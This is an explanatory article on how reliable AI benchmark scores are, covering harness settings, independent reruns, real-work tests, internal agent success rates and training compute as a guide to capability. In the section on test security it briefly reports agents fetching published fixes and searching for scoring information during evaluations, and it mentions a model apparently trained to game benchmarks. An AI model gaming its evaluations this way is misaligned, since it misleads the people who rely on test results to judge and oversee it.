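Many reports of large harness effects come from single runs on few tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness setting moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, or four tasks out of 15. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings moved its score by 13 points, or two tasks.

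### How much budget is enough?

A capable model can score poorly if the test limits how much it can write. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gave an agent a limit of 115,000 output tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. The agent passed 1 of 48 attempts at building circuit simulations, because it usually reached the limit before it had built anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. The higher limit also cut the energy used per solved task at least eightfold, because far fewer attempts failed.

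The researchers checked that the limit itself made the difference. In four more attempts, they told the agent that it still had 115,000 tokens but actually allowed it 230,000, and it passed all four.

Extra budget doesn't help every model equally. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 general tasks at different reasoning budgets:

| Model | Low budget | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
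| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 34.2% | 55.9% |

OpenAI's model leads at every budget, but its lead shrinks from 25.5 points to 4.3. A reader who saw only the low-budget scores would think Google was far behind.

Raising the token budget eventually stops improving a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Testers who want an upper limit on a model's ability should therefore raise the budget until the score levels off, though a better harness might still raise the score further.

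Hardware can affect scores too. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. Settings like these could easily account for differences of a few points between developers' scores.

### Do independent tests confirm developers' scores?

On simple question-and-answer tests, they mostly do. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its results with the developers' own:

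| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |

The developers' scores are higher than Epoch's for six of the seven models, but the average difference across all seven is only 1.1 points. Epoch's results have standard errors of two to three points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The comparison rules out large exaggeration on this test, but consistent exaggeration of a point or two would be hard to detect.

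Larger mismatches happen. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the difference to test settings, but developers often don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which ones.

Independent scores can also be too low. Outsiders often run open models through hosting companies, and Epoch found that some of these companies cut answers short or returned empty ones. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and a generic one. A developer's higher score may therefore measure its model's ability more accurately.

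Usually only one party has reported a model's score on a given benchmark, so it can't be compared with anyone else's result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected scores for nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and 98.2% of the pairings had results from only one party. Among 181 sets of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, 52% contained scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the disagreement is noise.

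The settings that might explain the remaining differences in scores are usually missing. For 180 pairings with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained only 17% of them on average.

Developers' comparisons with their rivals have a similar weakness. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Only eight developers reran rival models under the same conditions as their own.

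Published numbers can also change. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI altered five metrics in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending partly on the harness and the run. That reasonably explains small changes, but a developer that revises a rival's score by almost ten points should explain publicly what changed.

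For a score to be valid, the test also has to be secure, with the answers out of the agent's reach. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the agent fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they discarded those runs and blocked the network. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 evaluation looked for information about how it was scored.

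## Do high scores carry over to real work?

A test can be free of leaks, hard enough and fairly run, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. An excellent spelling test, for example, would be a poor way to find novelists. A programming benchmark has the same problem when investors use its scores to judge how well a model could do office work.

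Validity can also change as a test grows, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as test makers add longer tasks.

### Why checkable tasks can flatter a model

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, because having experts read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task, because it requires grading a huge number of attempts. But it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

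So developers train their models most effectively on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Suppose a computer can check 40% of the work in some job, and a model succeeds at 95% of that part and 50% of the rest. A benchmark made of the checkable work gives the model 95%, but its success rate across the whole job is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%

The benchmark can also exaggerate progress. If the model's success rates a year earlier were 75% and 45%, its benchmark score has risen by 20 points, but its success rate on the whole job has risen by only 11 points.

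Test makers add to the problem when they choose tasks that current models fail but that models might pass in a year or two. This is a sensible way to keep a test useful, but it leaves out work that seems far beyond AI.

The skills may still transfer. A model that learns to find its own mistakes in code may also get better at finding mistakes in a contract. Measuring how much transfers requires tests that people grade, or evidence from people who use the models.

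### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, then picks the better one or declares a tie. When OpenAI launched the test, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

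The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for clients. The projects include architectural plans, animated videos and small games. Freelancers took about 29 hours on average to complete each one. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 passed 1.7%, or about four of the 240.

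GPT-5 therefore scored more than 20 times as high on one test of paid work as on the other. (Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging today's systems.)

Results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ partly because they test different types of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. Many Remote Labor Index projects require the AI to produce video, sound or 3D models and to check how the result looks or sounds.

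The scoring rules also differ. An AI can win a GDPval comparison with a flawed report if the professional's report is worse, but a client may reject a whole project because of one broken file. Suppose a project has 20 parts that all have to be right, and the AI's chances on each part are independent:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
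| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

An AI that gets four out of five parts of a project right almost never delivers an acceptable project. For the same reason, a modest improvement in reliability could raise the score from near zero to more than 50%. A score of 2.5% is good evidence that a system can't replace freelancers yet, but poor evidence that it will take many years to do so.

A model that wins or ties half its comparisons in GDPval can't necessarily take over half the work. An employer also needs to know how bad its losing work is, and whether anyone would notice the mistakes before a customer did. GDPval also provides the necessary files and instructions with each task, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants.

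On SWE-Lancer, another benchmark made from paid jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the pay for a freelance software job and a model's chance of completing it. The total value of the jobs a model can do therefore doesn't show how hard those jobs were.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR added some tasks of this kind to its November 2026 tests. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The task is realistic because METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and a research company that wanted to automate its own research would need a system that could do similar work.

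According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's employees didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar was set below what METR would find useful, or if a borderline pass wasn't enough to make anyone want to use the design. Either way, the models improved a lot in a year but still didn't produce an evaluation METR wanted.

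The result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many designs METR scored and how often people's designs pass. If METR had scored 20 designs and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Experienced researchers also discard many of their own ideas, so a result of zero might not be as bad as it seems.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) used when it examined Opus 5.5 before its release. A test like this compares the model's ratings with reference ratings. If the reference ratings come from people, a model can lose marks for disagreeing with those people about philosophy, even when its reasoning is sound.

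Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. The evidence supports the view that models are worse at tasks that need judgement than at work that can be easily checked, but there is too little of it to tell whether the gap is closing.

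### What happens when programmers use the models

Another way to check a score is to test whether the model helps people get more done. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks from their own projects and allowed AI tools on a random half. The programmers expected the tools to save time, but took 19% longer with them. Models of that period already did well on programming benchmarks, so their scores were a poor guide to how much they helped people who knew their code thoroughly.

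That finding is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which newer models seemed to speed programmers up materially. But the trial had become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks that would have shown the biggest time savings, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the raw data suggests. Many programmers had also started running several agents at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer measured how much work it took.

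METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. So the newer model's advantage carried over to people using it. But this was a pilot on one task, with a result that a computer can measure, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 would help as much with work that needs judgement.

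Writing code faster also helps little if the project rejects it. For a March 2026 note called *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and maintainers decide whether to merge (accept) it. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. If that rate held for every model, maintainers would accept about 40% of the solutions from a model that scored 80%. However, the agents in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would.

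OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found the opposite fault, in which tests rejected good code. The errors don't cancel out, because they occur on different tasks.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

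The first two figures are compatible if writing code is only part of what it takes to release software. Suppose it accounts for a share c of the total work, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) without changing anything else. The whole process then becomes

1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

times as fast. For that to equal 1.3, c has to be about 36%. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But it shows how a large improvement in coding could add fairly little to finished products when testing, design and decisions still take as long as before.

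Checking results can become a bottleneck even in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the results had formal versions, which a computer can check, but most professions have no similar way to catch mistakes.

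### How often agents succeed inside AI companies

The most direct evidence comes from developers' records of what happens when their own staff hand work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how coding agents affect the company's research and where their performance is uneven. The Rundown AI gives these success rates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
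|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% is the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. That share doubled in seven months, and the share for the longer tasks almost tripled. But the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

The mix of tasks that researchers delegate could greatly affect agents' overall success rate, because success varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and the share of checks rose from 10% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without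 any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI had announced earlier, in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can finish some very long tasks and still fail most shorter ones, so this claim is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. But an employer probably wouldn't describe a human intern with that success rate as able to do tasks that take days.

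In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Like the scores on METR's evaluation-design task, these comments suggest that the agents' judgement is weak but can improve.

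Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of all the work rather than a success rate on delegated work, and it allows supervision. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution.

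### Are METR's horizons 33 times too long?

The author and investor Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to challenge forecasts based on METR's chart. Focusing on horizons at 80% success, he finds that those extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implies and 41 times as long as Google's data implies. The Google data comes from the company's published model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal gives the real-world horizons behind these ratios as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

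The long horizons in this comparison are estimated from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR.

OpenAI's two October success rates are enough for a rough check of the 16 minutes. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The odds of success are 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer ones, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds by about 1.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. Getting from 0.85 to 4 takes about 3.4 halvings, which brings 2.8 hours down to 16 minutes. The same method gives these horizons:

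| OpenAI's delegated tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

Naam's figure for OpenAI agrees with the published rates, but it is sensitive to small changes in the data. The calculation extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 50% of the shorter tasks instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, more than twice as long.

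The table only partly supports Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts. Between March and October, the 80% horizon rose by only about 30%, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but not dramatically. The change in what researchers delegated affects both growth rates.

Impossible tasks could explain some of the shortfall at 80%. If one delegated task in five can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong, no system can do better than 80% overall. Removing a fifth of the tasks as impossible would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 to about 44 minutes. METR, by contrast, tries to remove broken tasks from its suite. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum, but somebody would have to examine the failures behind a company's success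 rates to tell whether the agent was weak or the request was unreasonable.

The extrapolated side of the ratio is 8.8 hours (16 minutes multiplied by 33). If GPT-6 Astra's reported working week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, as with earlier models, the 80% horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours, which is consistent with the 8.8 hours.

Another of Naam's comparisons is weaker. It uses an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. By the same rule of thumb, the 50% horizon would be between 107 and 267 hours, far longer than a working week. Much of the ratio therefore seems to come from the extrapolation rather than from a gap between METR's tasks and real ones.

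The biggest problem is that OpenAI and METR measure human time differently. OpenAI's task lengths are for its own researchers, who presumably know their code and experiments well. METR's are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in its small comparison. At 50% success, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, so familiarity alone could explain the whole gap if newcomers take 18 times as long. At 80% success, the same adjustment would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold.

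That adjustment is uncertain, because it is based on few tasks and OpenAI's researchers may also delegate work on code they don't know. METR's times are uncertain too, since most of those in the November suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler considered an error in these times of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which alone would put Naam's ratio anywhere from 14 to 76.

Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a list of jobs that a manager can delegate without supervision. The 33-fold ratio is much weaker evidence that the chart overstates what the models can do, because it combines a difference in tasks with a difference in who measured the times. OpenAI could separate the two by timing skilled outsiders on a sample of its delegated tasks, with the same instructions and files that the agents received.

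## How well does computing power indicate capability?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one multiplication or addition.

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token it reads. For such models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

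6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give an estimate about 18 times too high.

Researchers expect compute to indicate capability because of scaling laws, which they found by training many models of different sizes. A common form is

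L = F + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. F is the error that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. More compute lets a developer raise N and D, so the error falls smoothly towards F, and developers can use small training runs to predict the results of large ones.

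Benchmark scores measure how well a model answers questions, which matters more to customers than how well it predicts text, but they follow compute less closely than text prediction does. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times as much compute raised the logit of the score by 0.79 on average, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%.

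### Four kinds of compute

The formula covers one training run. Developers also use compute for experiments and for running finished models (inference). The chips a developer owns or rents have to provide compute for all three.

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A company's best-known model may therefore account for a small part of its research effort.

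The total stock of chips shows what a developer could train next. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second but managing 40% of that in practice. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they could do

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If customers and experiments occupy 90% of the chips, the training run gets only 3.1 × 10^25.

Inference compute could also affect how fast a developer improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company whose AI systems do part of its research. The number of these automated researchers depends on the compute available to run them, not on how much went into training them. Two developers with equally large training runs could therefore improve at very different rates.

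### How closely scores follow compute

Ho and colleagues compared training compute with the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They used the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they looked within three families of Llama models, since models in a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Ten times as much compute then adds 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 ECI points, which is eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The estimate ranges from about 7 to 11 points depending on the family, and each family has only four models.

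Zhang and colleagues studied how high a score a developer can reach with a given amount of compute. For each amount, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. This score rises with compute along an S-shaped curve. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on the science test GPQA.

Curves fitted to older models were then tested on newer ones. If a curve still holds, 2% of the new models should score above it. On four of six tests, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a curve that was far too high would have 0% of models above it and would also be within two points. Across all six tests, the S-shaped curve missed the 2% target by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute clearly helps to predict the ceiling, but the improvement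 on this measure is modest.

The clearest failure was on MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems, where newer models kept exceeding the old ceiling. By the end of the study, models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models can apparently learn to solve competition problems but store fewer facts than large ones.

The same difference appears among frontier models, many of which are closed. In Epoch AI's data, scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME math competition did not. Compute is therefore a better guide to a frontier model's scientific knowledge than to its mathematics, though this comparison covers fewer models than the one for open models.

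### The spread at a fixed amount of compute

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores among the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, and about 45% among those from major developers. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to get the same result.

Models from the same developer also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. With a slope of 0.79, that is a difference of 1.27 in the logit, so two models from one company with the same training compute could score 35% and 65%.

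Later training can widen the gap further. Zhang and colleagues mention a small model built on Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. The first model's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests it was trained specifically to score well on benchmarks, but the researchers didn't investigate.

These models are mostly small and old, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. The spread among today's frontier models may be narrower, since fewer developers can afford to train them and those developers all employ experts.

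### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers often multiply compute by this efficiency gain to get "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because each year chips give 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become three times as efficient.

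The last of these numbers is very uncertain. Tadepalli's estimate from October 2026, the newest, is about 2.5 times a year. It combines three estimates for training with one for inference. The inference estimate carries the most weight and measures how quickly the compute needed for a fixed GPQA Diamond score has fallen. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency grows six times a year. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, including gains from reasoning training.

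The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. When an inefficient model is the first to reach a level, the next model to reach it looks like a large advance in efficiency.

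Comparing models from different companies can greatly overstate how quickly training becomes more efficient. In one extreme case, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gap were a month of progress, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The gap instead shows that the two companies differed in efficiency at the same time.

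### Catching up with a third of the compute

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later, a smaller rival has only 10^26 FLOP, but its algorithms are three times as efficient as the first company's were. Its effective compute is

3 × 10^26 = 3 × 10^26

so the two models should be about equally capable. An outsider who looked only at compute would expect the rival's model to be clearly worse. With an efficiency gain of g times a year, making up a threefold gap takes 12 × ln(3) / ln(g) months:

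| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Months to make up a threefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 14 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 7 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 6 |
| MIRI | 60× | – | 3 |

But the rival has only matched an older model, and the first company has probably improved on it since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If both companies grow that fast and both improve their algorithms threefold a year, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The smaller company, with a third of the compute, then stays about five months behind (ln(3) / ln(15) of a year). The slope from Ho and colleagues gives a similar answer: a model trained with a third of the compute scores about 4.4 ECI points lower, a lag of nearly four months.

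The example also assumes that algorithms help small and large training runs equally. Epoch AI's essay describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gain changes steadily between those points, cutting the compute to a third lowers the gain from 26 times to about 16. A smaller developer may therefore gain less from a published idea than its larger rival does.

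*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that this bias towards large runs may be partly a choice. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would benefit from it. A developer with a fixed supply might find methods that work better at small scale.

### Compute that the formula misses

A model can also improve through training that adds little to its total training compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had needed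 $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold reduction is approximate and varies between benchmarks.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", but the usual compute estimate counts only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written, and the uncounted compute behind those larger models may help explain why Microsoft ranked second in efficiency, just behind Nvidia, in the study by Mertens and colleagues.

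Finally, a model can do more computation while it answers. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 2 × 10^16 for a 100,000-token answer. The longer answer may be much better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on Claw-Eval showed, but the model's training compute is the same for both.

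### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 broke the pattern and "very likely" used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier that year. OpenAI had found that extra post-training gave better returns than extra pre-training. Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and competitors were catching up.

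The evidence is indirect. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports the same conclusion but takes it from Epoch, so it isn't a second measurement. Still, the claim requires only that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 used slightly less than Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much as Grok 4. These estimates would have to be off by a combined factor of around four to reverse the order.

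GPT-5 was nevertheless far more capable, scoring 2.65 on the scale Ho and colleagues built, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about a year's progress at the time. Ranking the two models by the compute used in their final training runs would put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's total spending on research compute did rise along with capability, and Epoch estimates that it grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected the next generation to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods to larger models.

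### Estimating compute from outside

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the computing power used to train it. Leading closed developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders base their estimates on the hardware used or the money spent.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the training run, so small uncertainties in each factor compound. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, suppose an outsider knows only that the company used 80,000 to 120,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% of their maximum speed. The total could be from 1.2 × 10^26 to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fivefold range.

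The money method divides the cost of a training run by the price of compute. At $2 an hour for one of the chips in the example, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch's figure of around $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 implies 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used a far higher estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. At the same price, that much compute would have cost $5.5 billion, more than Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's entire research compute budget for 2024. The LifeArchitect.ai estimate is probably too high by a factor of ten or more.

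A tenfold error in estimated compute can change a study's conclusions. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute, partly by comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5. The logit of the MMLU-Pro score rose by 2.5 between the two models, while compute alone predicted a rise of 2.9. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, the prediction falls to 2.1. Among the larger models from major developers, the logit rose by only 0.47 for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of 0.79. Using that lower rate as well reduces the prediction to 1.3, about half the actual rise.

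Mertens and colleagues warn that the LifeArchitect.ai figures are uncertain, and they found that compute still mattered most at the frontier when they left out the models that relied on those figures. That conclusion may well be right, but the 80% to 90% estimate is too precise for the data.

### Compute thresholds in law

Two well-known laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

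California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents. Developers that also exceed a revenue threshold have further duties.

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. A rule based on benchmark scores would apply only after the model existed, and would have the same problems with leaked and saturated tests. A compute threshold also means that most universities and small companies don't have to prove their models are harmless, because they can't afford to train models that large. At the price above, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. The threshold doesn't have to identify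 dangerous models by itself, as long as it picks out the ones that deserve proper testing.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3 to 60 times a year and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds. Eventually, somebody might train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. A card that managed 10^14 operations a second could do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. Reducing the compute needed from 10^25 FLOP to that level would take about seven years if efficiency tripled each year, or three and a half if it rose tenfold, provided the gains carried over to such small runs.

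The largest training runs keep growing, so more models cross a fixed compute threshold each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but it would also miss efficient models that are as capable as the ones above it. Lowering it would include more of the efficient models, along with more that are not near the frontier.

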